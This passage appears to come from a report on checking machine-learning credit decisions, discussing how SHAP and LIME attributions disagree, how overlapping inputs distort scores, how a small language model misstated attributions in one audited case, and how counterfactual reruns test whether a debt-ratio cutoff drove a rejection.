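SHAP scores are estimates, so a mismatch with an explanation may come from errors in the scores. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the comparison cases they chose and on the estimation method.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, examined how stable such scores were for a credit-risk program by comparing SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the program's behaviour around one case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but their rankings of those eight had a correlation of only 0.43, which was not statistically significant. LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP. Whether a narrative ranks inputs correctly can therefore depend on which method the developer chose.

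Some effects also changed direction between applicants. Income, for example, moved the risk in one direction for 53% of applicants and in the other for the rest, which Pratama and Tseng compare to a coin flip. But this variation doesn't show that any individual score was wrong, because the same income may be ample for a small loan and too low for a large one.

SHAP scores can also understate the effect of an input that overlaps with another. A previous default ranked sixteenth of the program's 17 inputs, although it was a leading predictor in a simpler model. Pratama and Tseng attribute the low rank to the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects credit history. A narrative could therefore match the SHAP scores but omit a previous default that had affected the decision.

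A language model that misreports the scores it received makes a reporting error, whether or not those scores were right. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, a small model wrote that the applicant's age, income and loan purpose had raised the risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. Age was not among the four main inputs that the prompt listed with their scores. The model also left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest score. The results from Van den Bulck and colleagues also measure how accurately models report attributions, so a narrative with perfect marks could still misdescribe the program's reasons if the attributions did.

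Even exact scores would not show whether the 40% limit was a reason for the decision. In the earlier SHAP example, suppose the lender rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 55%. The applicant has a high debt ratio and a missed payment, so the risk is 70%. If only the debt ratio were ordinary, the risk would be 60%, which is still a rejection. If only the missed payment were removed, it would be 50%, and the applicant would be accepted. The debt ratio has a SHAP score of 20 points, yet lowering it would not have changed the outcome. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses a cutoff at 40%.

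Rerunning the application with ratios on both sides of 40% answers that question more directly, but the altered applications have to make sense. If the form also lists income and debt payments, the tester should change the debt payments to match the new ratio, because otherwise the application contradicts itself and the model may react to the contradiction. The tester also has to try changing the ratio and the missed payment together. If each would be enough for a rejection, changing only one leaves the decision the same, which could wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

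An outside checker usually can't rerun the deciding model. The checker can still confirm that the 40% figure is in the lender's policy, but should mark the figure "supported" and the reason "untested".
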